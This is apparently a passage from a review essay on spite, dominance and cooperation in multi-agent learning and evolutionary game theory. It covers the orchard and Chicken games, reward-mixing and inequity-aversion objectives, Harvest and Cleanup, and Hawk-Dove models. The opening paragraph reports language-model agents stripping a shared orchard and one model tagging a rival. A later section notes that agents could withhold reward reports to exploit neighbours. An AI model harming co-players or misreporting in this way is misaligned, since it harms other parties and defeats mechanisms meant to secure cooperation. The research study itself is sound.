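Attacks may fail to protect a shared resource if they are too weak or too rare. In the orchard game of *OpenSocialJax*, five language-model agents play trials of up to 400 steps, and a hit removes an agent for 12 steps. The prompt includes the rule that a stripped patch never regrows, yet every team exhausted its orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its apples longest when playing with copies of itself, but it stopped holding back when it played with four other models that stripped the patches. In one game it identified the worst offender in its notes and wrote that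 "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." Two hits remove an agent for a total of 24 steps, only 6% of a full trial.

Agents can also sustain a shared resource without any means of attack. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had groups of four language-model agents draw on a shared energy reserve. The groups overdrew it when demand exceeded the fastest rate of renewal. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained the reserve under the same rules. At least in that setting, giving more weight to the future could have prevented depletion, as tagging did in the orchard.

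### Learned dominance hierarchies

Agents that meet repeatedly can also settle who gives way to whom. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents on the game of Chicken. In each episode the agents are paired at random, see only the identity of their opponent, and choose "hawk" or "dove". An agent's payoffs are:

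| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Aggressiveness is the share of rounds in which an agent plays hawk. One agent dominates another if its aggressiveness towards that opponent exceeds the opponent's towards it by more than 0.55.

Under these payoffs, a pair earns the most when one agent plays hawk and the other plays dove. Their total is then 3, compared with 0 if both play dove and −20 if both play hawk. The game therefore fails the condition 2R > T + S from the definition of a social dilemma. Taking turns as hawk would earn each agent 1.5 per round on average, but the agents settled into fixed roles.

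Rachum and colleagues found 248 different hierarchies across 300 groups, which suggests that rank depended on chance events early in training. Only 17 of the hierarchies contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. A middle-ranking agent played hawk against some opponents and dove against others, so its aggression depended on the opponent.

The agents needed to recognise each other to form this hierarchy. When the researchers added noise to the opponent's identity, the differences in aggressiveness within pairs shrank. In the commons game every rival appears in the same red, so agents there would struggle to learn such a hierarchy.

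A hierarchy can outlast most of the agents that formed it. Rachum and colleagues placed two experienced agents with four untrained ones, and the newcomers reproduced the old group's rankings among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with about 50% by chance. Experienced agents keep playing hawk against whichever agents take their former subordinates' positions, so when a newcomer resists, both agents lose 10 points. The experienced agent is repeating a choice that used to earn it 5 points, although the behavior could look like spiteful punishment.

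Establishing ranks can also limit fighting. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated animals that learn by reinforcement whom to fight and whose learning traits evolve over generations. Most fighting happened early, and pairs usually settled their relationship in the first contest. Low- and middle-ranking animals had the highest fighting costs.

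*Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) presents a second model, in which dominant animals can reduce their subordinates' access to resources, though doing so also disadvantages them somewhat. This interference evolved to an average strength of 6.76 in the model's units when reproductive success depended only on an animal's standing within its group, but to only 0.02 when success depended on the resources the animal obtained, whatever its group-mates got.

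Evolution in this model also set how rewarding an animal found an aggressive act in itself. That value ended up positive in all six conditions, ranging from 0.57 to 0.95. These animals therefore inherited a reward for aggression, whereas the agents in Chicken and the commons game learned only from the game's payoffs.

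## Agents given a concern for others' rewards

A designer can leave the game unchanged but train each agent on a reward that depends partly on its co-players' rewards, rather than rewarding aggression directly. Designers usually do this to produce cooperation, and it often works. However, one common version can make it worthwhile for an agent to harm a co-player even when doing so brings it no apples.

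### Three ways to alter the reward

The simplest method is reward mixing, which adds a share w of the co-players' average reward to the agent's own:

U = own reward + w × co-players' average reward

A selfish agent has w = 0. With a single rival, an agent at w = 1 values the rival's apples as much as its own, and at w = −1 it is rewarded for its lead. In the orchard example, tagging when apples are scarce (L = 0.4) gives the agent 4 more apples and the rival 5 fewer. This changes the agent's reward by 4 − 5w, so tagging raises its reward only if w is below 0.8. By the earlier calculation, tagging when apples are plentiful (L = 1.2) raises its reward only if w is below −0.2.

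A mild concern for the rival is therefore not enough to prevent fighting over scarce apples. If we also count the extra apple the rival picks while the agent aims, the first threshold rises from 0.8 to 1, because tagging then only moves apples from one agent to the other. But the threshold depends on the game. Wang and colleagues produced peaceful policies with w = 0.5 in their version of Gathering.

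Inequity aversion, the second method, penalises differences between agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the formula from behavioural economics:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is the reward of co-player j, and N is the number of agents. The weight α sets the penalty for having less than others, and β sets the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Since agents rarely eat apples at the same moment, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less.

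With two agents, inequity aversion amounts to reward mixing with a weight w that depends on who is ahead. An agent chooses as if w = −α/(1 + α) when it is behind and w = β/(1 − β) when it is ahead. The same agent can therefore be hostile to a rival with more reward than it has and considerate to one with less.

The third method uses social value orientation, a measure from psychology that uses an angle to express how an agent weighs its own reward against that of others. One version sets U = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' reward, which leads to the same choices as reward mixing with w = tan φ. At 0° the agent counts only its own reward, at 45° it weighs both equally, and at 90° it counts only the others' reward.

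The table shows when tagging is worthwhile in the orchard under each objective. For inequity aversion, "behind" means behind by at least 10 apples, so that one tag does not change who is ahead.

| Objective | Scarce apples (L = 0.4) | Plentiful apples (L = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mixing | w below 0.8 | w below −0.2 |
| Inequity aversion, agent level or ahead | β below 0.44 | never |
| Inequity aversion, agent behind | always | α above 0.25 |
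| Social value orientation (weighted sum) | angle below 38.7° | angle below −11.3° |

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the angle differently, as a target for how rewards should be divided:

θ = arctan(co-players' average reward / own reward)

U = own reward − c × |target angle − θ|

The constant c sets how much the target matters. A 45° agent meets its target with any equal split, even if everyone gets very little. Taken literally, the formula also gives even a "selfish" 0° agent a slight incentive to keep its co-players' rewards low, because any reward they earn moves θ away from its target.

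### Two games with a fining beam

Most experiments with these objectives use two games, Harvest and Cleanup, usually with five agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. Harvest resembles the commons game. Its apples regrow only near other apples, so agents need to leave some uneaten. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean enough. The river starts each episode too dirty for any apples to grow, and waste keeps building up in it. Somebody has to clean it, but an agent that does so earns nothing while the others eat.

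The beam in these games deducts points, like the one in Gao and Ventresca's experiment. The target loses 50 points and the shooter loses 1, and the target stays in play. A selfish agent gains nothing from a hit unless the hit changes what the target does later.

The selfish populations trained by McKee and colleagues fired their beams so often at first that their returns were negative, then quickly learned to stop. In the commons game, where hits removed competitors, selfish agents later took up tagging again. This difference supports the view that tagging in the commons game was instrumental, since McKee's selfish agents gave up a beam that brought them no advantage. They still failed to cooperate, often stripping the orchard in Harvest and leaving the river dirty in Cleanup.

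### The dislike of having more

Hughes and colleagues found that a dislike of having more than others worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents in a group had it, two consistently cleaned the river, and the group collected far more than selfish agents did. Cleaning is the quickest way for such an agent to reduce its guilt, because it grows apples for the others. In Harvest the improvement was small. They attribute this to a noisier signal, since the feeling of being ahead depends on exactly where the apples are, which changes quickly.

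The timing of the penalty also mattered. The benefits of restraint or cleaning come late, and agents trained by trial and error have trouble connecting them to earlier actions. Inequity aversion penalises an agent as soon as it pulls ahead. When the researchers delayed this penalty in Cleanup, it no longer helped.

Agents penalized for having more than others are easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and note that cooperation required a whole population of such agents. In the orchard example, an agent with β = 0.5 will not tag a rival that is level with it or behind, even when apples are scarce, but a selfish rival will tag that agent, which loses 5 apples each time.

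Exploitation can also arise among agents that all have the same concern for each other. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents in Cleanup, with eight runs for each objective:

| Objective | Group's return per episode | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Reward mixing | 1,530 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 |

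With reward mixing, the group did best overall but split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. An agent that values others' apples highly enough can get a high altered reward without eating any, and the formula does not favour an even split. No agent had to attack another for this to happen, so counting beam hits would not reveal it.

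Agents with inequity aversion shared the rewards more evenly, but the weights were hard to set. An agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. In Mohamed and colleagues' tuning runs, agents with a strong dislike of having more than others stopped eating altogether, so the final experiments used a weak one. Hughes and colleagues also searched over many weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

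### The dislike of having less: punishment or envy

In Harvest, the dislike of having less than others improved results much more than the dislike of having more, and it was enough for one agent in five to have it. An agent that strips a patch pulls ahead while doing so, which gives the envious agent a reason to fine it. The overharvester therefore loses 50 points close to when it overharvests. Over many episodes, the others learned to harvest more sustainably. As in Cleanup, delaying the penalty for inequality undermined the effect.

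Agents lost a large share of the gains from this cooperation to fines, each of which cancelled the value of fifty apples. Hughes and colleagues found this by comparing the apples that agents ate with the points they had left after fines.

In Cleanup, disliking having less than others did not help. Agents that stay in the orchard earn more than those that clean, so a cleaner with this dislike has reason to fine them. But a fine can only push them to try something else, without making cleaning more attractive.

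If agents have no way to punish each other, the dislike of having less can make cooperation harder. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) derives how inequity aversion changes the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When only one player defects, the cooperator's payoff falls from S to S − α(T − S), and the defector's falls from T to T − β(T − S). With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), greed disappears once β exceeds 0.25, because exploiting a cooperator then brings less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But α increases the fear of cooperating, because it lowers an exploited cooperator's payoff from 0 to −4α.

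In another experiment by Hughes and colleagues, harming the other agent had no practical use. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one had twice as many as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the richer agent's remaining apples, but it received none of them. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button and, as theory predicts, did not, but agents that disliked having less did. Envy is the better description here, because the agents were not protecting a shared resource or teaching the other agent restraint.

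This is close to spite, but it does not meet the definition used so far, because the agent lost no apples by pressing the button. The agent also gained, since its altered reward rose when the gap shrank. The experiment shows that designers can create a motive to harm others by writing it into the reward, but it is not evidence that such a motive emerges by itself.

Whether fines are useful punishment depends largely on why the target is ahead. In Harvest, a recent lead is a fairly good sign of overharvesting. It would be a worse sign in one version of the game from *Fairness over Equality*, where five agents get half a point per apple and five get one and a half. An agent with the higher reward per apple could harvest carefully and still be ahead, which would give an envious co-player a reason to fine it. The paper counts firing at agents that are not defecting as a form of defection. An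 experimenter could measure envy in this version by comparing how often agents fine careful high-reward agents and overharvesters.

Envy can also lead agents to attack each other so often that the group's return becomes negative. Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents in a similar Harvest game and got an average group return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only beam hits can make returns negative in this game, and each hit lowers the group's return by 51 points. The average therefore implies about 38 hits per episode, or more if the agents also ate apples. However, the 95% interval was ±4,576 across eight runs, so a few runs with very large losses probably account for most of the average.

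Not all the firing in these experiments was due to envy. With nine agents, the average return was −12,818 under inequity aversion and −2,268 under reward mixing. Agents under reward mixing value their co-players' rewards, so they have no obvious reason to fine them so heavily. Some of these groups may have failed to learn what their altered rewards favoured.

Useful retaliation can arise without any concern for others' rewards. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained selfish agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Each agent chose a partner after seeing what the others had done in their last game. At first they all defected. From about episode 2,500, they increasingly chose cooperators and exploited them. Exploitation fell sharply from about episode 5,000 as agents learned to defect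 against exploiters, and after about 15,000 episodes they mostly cooperated. Many had learned to copy their partner's previous move. Agents paired at random never learned to cooperate.

This retaliation was instrumental, because defecting against a defector earns 1 point instead of 0. It also ends when the other agent starts cooperating, whereas a dislike of having less persists as long as the other agent is ahead, whatever it does.

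### Mixed and uniform populations

Agents in the same group can differ in their concern for others' rewards. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, one envious agent could change how four others harvested, whereas guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

McKee and colleagues studied mixed groups more systematically. They trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate apple patches, drawing five agents at random for each episode. In 12 uniform populations per game, all agents shared a target angle of 0°, 45° or 90°. In 80 mixed populations per game, the agents' angles varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives some of the results. Equality is measured on the same kind of scale as in the commons game.

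| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists, at 90°, collected a lot of reward but divided it very unequally. Because they were all trained to favour others' rewards, most of them did the unselfish work and a few specialised in eating. The mixed populations with an average of 75° shared much more evenly and had by far the highest return in Cleanup. Across all populations, the median return was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, both in Harvest (27.8 against 15.8) and in Cleanup (14.4 against 4.2).

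McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but their comparison does not separate the effect of diversity from that of how altruistic the agents were. They tested no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations may have done well because their agents were slightly less altruistic than the 90° ones, not because they differed from each other. At 45°, where they tested both kinds of population, the difference in returns was small. Among mixed populations with high average angles, those with a wider spread of angles had somewhat higher median returns in Harvest, but there was no clear effect in Cleanup. The researchers also chose the constant c by testing populations of 90° agents, and that value may not have suited the others.

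The angles did affect what individual agents learned. In one well-performing population per game, agents with higher angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, stayed further from others and cleaned more waste. Staying away from others is a peaceful alternative to defending territory by tagging, as agents did in the commons game.

McKee and colleagues tested only angles from 0° to 90°, so none of the populations contained an agent designed to be hostile. At −45°, the weighted-sum version rewards an agent for its own reward minus others' rewards. Adding a few such agents to a population of agents concerned for others' rewards would show how well that concern holds up against them.

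Mixed populations can also serve as training partners. Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023) found in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that learning to respond to agents with varied social value orientations helped with unfamiliar co-players in some situations. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), each agent's concern for the others varied at random during training, and agents were uncertain about it. Reciprocity and teams emerged without anyone deciding in advance who should help whom.

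### When rewards are hidden or change

All three formulas require each agent to have access to its co-players' rewards. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but competing companies would have little reason to let their agents share that information.

Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then use the same predictor to estimate its co-players' rewards. An agent that has earned a point by eating an apple predicts that another agent eating an apple also earns one. During training, each agent still needs access to what the others observe and do, but not to their rewards.

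In Cleanup, inequity aversion worked better with these estimates than with true rewards. The group's return rose from 964 to 1,353, and the poorest agent's from 96 to 252. The improvement probably came less from the estimates than from a forecast of each agent's future rewards, which the researchers had also added. The forecast gave cleaners credit for apples that had yet to grow. It backfired when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup then earned nothing, even though their estimates of current rewards remained accurate.

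Estimated rewards did not reliably prevent fighting either. In Harvest, one version of reward mixing that used them averaged −1,604, again with enormous variation between runs. Small improvements in this game may not come from concern for others, since rescaling an agent's own reward, without adding any such concern, raised the group's return from 211 to 302.

The agents in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also value increases in others' future rewards, along with a more equal distribution of those rewards. One test made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. This method, too, requires knowledge of the other agents' rewards.

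Another difficulty is that rewards may change during training, for instance because a sensor wears out or demand rises. Altmann and colleagues designed a method, DRIVE, that adjusts its incentives automatically. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the sender's reward. Before learning, the sender adds this difference to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector who exploits a cooperator would learn from a reward of 0 instead of 4, and the cooperator from 4 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, even if all the payoffs double.

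The researchers tested DRIVE with rewards that rose steadily, decayed, jumped in steps or oscillated. It kept agents cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game and a 12-agent version of Harvest, except for brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. A rival method, in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, usually deteriorated.

Inequity aversion also performed poorly, but the test was not very fair. Altmann and colleagues used α = 5 and β = 0.05, which had worked best for Hughes and colleagues in other games. In the Altmann group's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, β must exceed 1/3 to remove greed. Doubling all payoffs does not change this threshold, so the failure there reflects badly chosen weights more than changing rewards.

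More cooperation did not always mean less tagging. In the 12-agent Harvest, where a hit again removes the target for 25 steps, agents exchanging fixed tokens were more peaceful than DRIVE agents in most conditions with changing rewards. A two-agent version helps explain why a more peaceful group can harvest less. Two peaceful agents earned about 0.3 each per step, while an aggressor and its victim earned about 0.9 and −0.01. So the pair collected more in total when one kept stunning the other, much as some tagging helped the group in the commons game.

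DRIVE also depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. A defector that never sends its reward to its neighbours receives no penalty and keeps the full gain from exploiting them. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent misses out on the benefits of mutual adjustment, but they concede that no scheme based on self-reported rewards can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

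Even honest agents may disagree about what a fair outcome is. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues point out that the usual test games have a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. They show that several methods for achieving cooperation fail when separately trained agents prefer different cooperative outcomes. Inequity aversion seems vulnerable to this problem. Suppose agent A gets 1.5 points per apple and has eaten 10, while agent B gets 0.5 points per apple and has eaten 20. If A compares apples and B compares points, each concludes that it has less and so has a reason to fire at the other.

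## Fighting and spite in evolutionary models and artificial life

In the inequity-aversion experiments, designers chose how much each agent disliked having less than others. In animals, natural selection can shape how readily an individual fights and perhaps how much it cares about its rivals' losses. Evolutionary models treat a payoff as a change in an individual's expected number of offspring. Strategies with higher payoffs than others become more common, even if no individual learns.

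### Why fighting animals hold back

Many male snakes wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but do not strike a rival that exposes its side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) looked for a way such restraint could benefit the individual. They doubted the accepted explanation, that serious fighting would harm the species, because selection between groups is effective only in rather special circumstances.

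They introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Once nearly everyone follows such a strategy, no rare alternative can do better. If E(A, B) is the payoff to A when it meets B, strategy I is an ESS if one of these holds for every alternative J:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The second line deals with ties. If an alternative does as well against strategy I as I does against itself, then I must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. Otherwise, the alternative could slowly accumulate by chance.

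Maynard Smith and Price then simulated contests in which an animal could use harmless tactics, use dangerous ones or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning was worth 60 points, a serious injury cost 100, and uninjured animals got up to 20 for a short contest. They compared five strategies:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees from them.
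- Hawk always uses them, until it wins or is too badly hurt to continue.
- Bully attacks, but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back.
- Retaliator uses them only in reply.
- Prober-Retaliator also attacks unprovoked now and then, and presses on if the opponent doesn't hit back.

These are some of the average payoffs, from 2,000 contests of each type:

| Strategy | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
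|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

Hawks do very well against mice, but in a population of hawks a mouse does better by running away, so Hawk is unstable. In a population of retaliators, no strategy scores higher than Retaliator. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy, but it doesn't quite meet their exact definition, because Mouse scores the same as Retaliator against both retaliators and mice. Mice could therefore drift into the population, and if they exceeded 7% of it, Prober-Retaliator would become the main type.

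Restraint also depends on the consequences of attacking and retreating. If a single dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, Hawk would be stable, because whoever struck first would usually win. Hawk would also be stable if retreating were as harmful as being injured, as it might be for an animal whose reproduction depends entirely on one fight.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The two-strategy version that people now usually teach, with hawks and doves, appears in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). The 1973 paper has no dove strategy. In the two-strategy version, two animals compete for a resource that adds V to the winner's fitness. A hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury, which reduces its fitness by C. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. When two hawks or two doves meet, each has an equal chance of winning.

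| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove earns | 0 | V/2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Hawks become more common as long as they earn more than doves. The difference between the two averages simplifies to (V − pC)/2, which is zero when

p = V/C

With V = 2 and C = 6, the stable share of hawks is one third, and both types have an average payoff of 2/3. If only 10% were hawks, a hawk would average 1.6 and a dove 0.9, so hawks would spread. At 50%, a hawk would average 0 and a dove 0.5, so hawks would decline. The model does not distinguish between a population where a third of the animals always escalate and one where every animal escalates a third of the time.

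A population of doves would average 1 each. It would not last, because a lone hawk in it would earn 2.

A more valuable resource raises the share of hawks in proportion, and the share of encounters that become fights, p², rises faster still. With C fixed at 6:

| Value of resource | Share of hawks | Encounters between two hawks | Average payoff | Payoff if all were doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.5 |
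| 2 | 1/3 | 11% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 44% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 3 |

Doubling the resource's value, V, from 2 to 4 leaves the population no better off, because the added losses from injury cancel the gain. If V exceeds the loss from an injury, C, every animal escalates.

This is consistent with Gathering, where agents fought more when apples were scarce. V is what an animal gains by winning a particular contest, and that gain can be small when food is plentiful, because an animal that loses one apple can walk to the next tree.

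Maynard Smith and Parker mainly studied contests between animals that differ in some way both can recognise, such as which of them arrived first. If V is less than C, the rule "escalate if you were here first, otherwise retreat" is stable, and so is the opposite rule. Nobody gets hurt under either rule, and with V = 2 the animals get an average of 1, as much as in a population of doves. Fights occur again when the animals have imperfect information about who has which role.

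The agents that Rachum and colleagues trained on Chicken, which has the same structure, behaved much like this, using each other's identity to settle who gave way. If they had ignored identity, the calculation above would give a stable hawk rate of 5/13, or about 38%.

### Why small populations can favour costly harm

Hawks fight to win something. But an act that wins nothing, and lowers the actor's fitness by c and one other individual's by h, can still spread if the population is small enough.

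Take N individuals competing for a fixed number of places in the next generation, each with payoff W. If one of them commits the act, its share of the total payoff becomes

(W − c) / (NW − c − h)

The act spreads if this exceeds 1/N, the share the actor had before. Multiplying out gives N(W − c) > NW − c − h, and therefore

c < h/(N − 1)

The right side is the average loss among the other N − 1 individuals. The actor gets ahead if it loses less than they do on average. With h = 10 and c = 1:

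| Population size | Average loss of the others | Actor's loss | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | favours the act |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | favours the act |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1 | favours the act |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 12 | 0.91 | 1 | opposes the act |
| 101 | 0.1 | 1 | opposes the act |

The advantage doesn't shrink as the act becomes common. If k individuals each harm one other at random, each of them loses c + h(k − 1)/(N − 1) on average, while everyone else loses hk/(N − 1). The difference is still h/(N − 1) − c. In a population of ten, this advantage is only 0.11 points, but selection would spread the act until all ten commit it and each loses an average of 11 points.

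Selection produces spite because the number of places is fixed, so an individual's reproduction depends on how its payoff compares with the others'. With only two individuals there are no bystanders, but in larger populations the effect fades because every bystander gains as much from the victim's loss as the actor does, while only the actor gives up payoff to cause it.

So population size matters only because the harm falls on one individual. An act that harmed every competitor by h would spread whenever c was below h, however many competitors there were. N also includes only individuals that compete for the same places. Male fig wasps fight over the females inside a single fig, and Patel and colleagues note that the fighting intensifies sharply as the number of males in the fig falls, even though the forest may hold many wasps. Likewise, a tournament that keeps the better of two programs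 has an N of 2.

Hamilton reached the same condition through genetics in *Selfish and spiteful behaviour in an evolutionary model* (1970). Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) report in *Spite* that Hamilton at first thought selection could not favour spite, until discussions with Price changed his mind. Under Hamilton's rule, a helpful act spreads when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient and r is its relatedness to the actor. Relatedness is negative if the recipient is less likely than a random member of the population to share the actor's genes. If that random member can be the actor itself, the other members have an average relatedness to the actor of −1/(N − 1). Substituting this value for r and a harm, −h, for b gives h/(N − 1) > c again.

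Hamilton did not expect spite to matter much in nature, because very small populations tend to die out and in large ones the negative relatedness is tiny. Hamilton also found selfish explanations for many acts that looked spiteful. For example, some mosquito larvae kill nearby larvae before pupating but do not eat them. Hamilton's explanation was that a pupa is helpless and the neighbours might have eaten it.

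Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the ESS to finite populations and found that a player following one acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors'. In reward-mixing terms, the condition derived above describes an agent with w = −1, which maximises its own payoff minus the average of the others'. Each rival's payoff has a weight of 1/(N − 1) in that average, so the hostility is strongest in small populations.

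Economists have applied the idea to firms and to countries. A firm with market power might give up some profit to make its competitors lose more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, points out that such a firm is less likely to survive than if it maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can either share a resource peacefully or fight over it. Players with evolutionarily stable strategies reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept at a Nash equilibrium.

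The same arithmetic puts generous individuals at a relative disadvantage. An individual that loses c to give another b falls behind the average of the others by c + b/(N − 1), so a larger gift leaves it further behind. This may help explain why Forber and Smead found that raising the benefits of prosocial behaviour makes selection more likely to favour spite, a result Heydon (2023) examines in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*.

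Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as spite. Patel and colleagues accept the inequality but call the behaviour selfish, as they do with oversized territories. In their view, Hamilton's negative relatedness of −1/(N − 1) partly hides the actor's own benefit from reduced competition. They argue that true spite requires the actor to pick out victims who are less related to it than the bystanders are. Fire ants appear to do this. Foster and colleagues describe workers that carry one version of a gene and kill queens that lack it, which helps the queens that carry it. The workers are sterile, so they sacrifice no offspring.

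But in a more recent model, from *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals can evolve to damage the future environment at a cost to themselves and without regard to who will suffer, even in local populations of 50. This may be because, when offspring settle near their parents, harm that reaches distant places or later generations falls on less related individuals, even if the actor cannot tell individuals apart. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, likewise find that costly harm can emerge when individuals' connections evolve along with their behaviour.

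Patel and colleagues' distinction seems more useful for trained agents, because the training may select for giving up points to finish ahead.

### Spiteful preferences and the reactions of others

Behavior that harms both the actor and its opponent can also spread in large populations if it changes how others behave. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that the best reply to a Hawk is to flee, so an animal could gain by seeming uncontrollably violent. But if bluffing were easy, others would learn to discount it. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that musth in male elephants, when a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away, may be a signal that no animal can fake.

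To study this, economists let preferences evolve instead of actions. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* calls this the indirect approach. Each player chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences, which may include altruism or spite, but reproduces according to its actual payoff. The satisfaction a spiteful player gets from hurting a rival therefore does not itself help it reproduce.

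A small fishery shows how such a player can come out ahead. If one boat catches x and the other catches y, the first earns x(12 − x − y), because heavy fishing makes every fish more expensive to catch. A selfish player does best by catching (12 − y)/2, so it catches less if it expects the other to catch more. A spiteful player who maximises its own earnings minus its rival's always catches 6. These numbers are an illustration:

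| First player and second player | Catches | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Spiteful and selfish, preferences visible | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Spiteful and selfish, preferences hidden | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| Spiteful and spiteful | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

If the selfish player can see that its rival is spiteful, it cuts its catch to 3, and the spiteful player earns 18 instead of 16. Spite works as a commitment to fish heavily whatever happens. Two spiteful players ruin each other, so a population with only these two types would settle into a hawk-dove mix, with 2/11 of the players spiteful. If players could have any degree of spite, the stable degree would be a weight of −1/3 on the rival's earnings. Each player would then catch 4.5 and earn 13.5, less than the 16 each that two selfish players earn.

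Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that this kind of advantage exists in almost every game with continuous choices. For almost every family of distortions to a player's preferences, some degree of distortion benefits the player. A slight distortion barely lowers the player's payoff directly, because small deviations from the best choice hardly matter, and the rival's response usually has a larger effect. In the fishery, a player who puts a weight of −0.1 on its rival's earnings would lose 0.04 if the rival kept catching 4, but gains 0.48 once the rival has adjusted.

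However, the advantageous distortion can be altruism or overconfidence instead of spite, depending on the game. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises earlier models in which altruism is stable when each player's actions help the other, and spite is stable when they hurt the other, as in the fishery. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov finds that spite is stable for a large set of parameters in games with quadratic payoffs like these.

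The mechanism depends on rivals knowing what a player wants. With hidden preferences, the selfish player in the fishery keeps catching 4, and the spiteful one earns 12 instead of the 16 a selfish player would have earned. Possajennikov finds that only selfish preferences are stable when players lack this information. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, prove more generally that if nobody can observe anyone's preferences, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs. A player may still have other preferences, but these cannot benefit the player by moving everyone to a different outcome. In an intermediate case, Heifetz and colleagues give an example where players observe preferences with some error and the population still does not become purely selfish.

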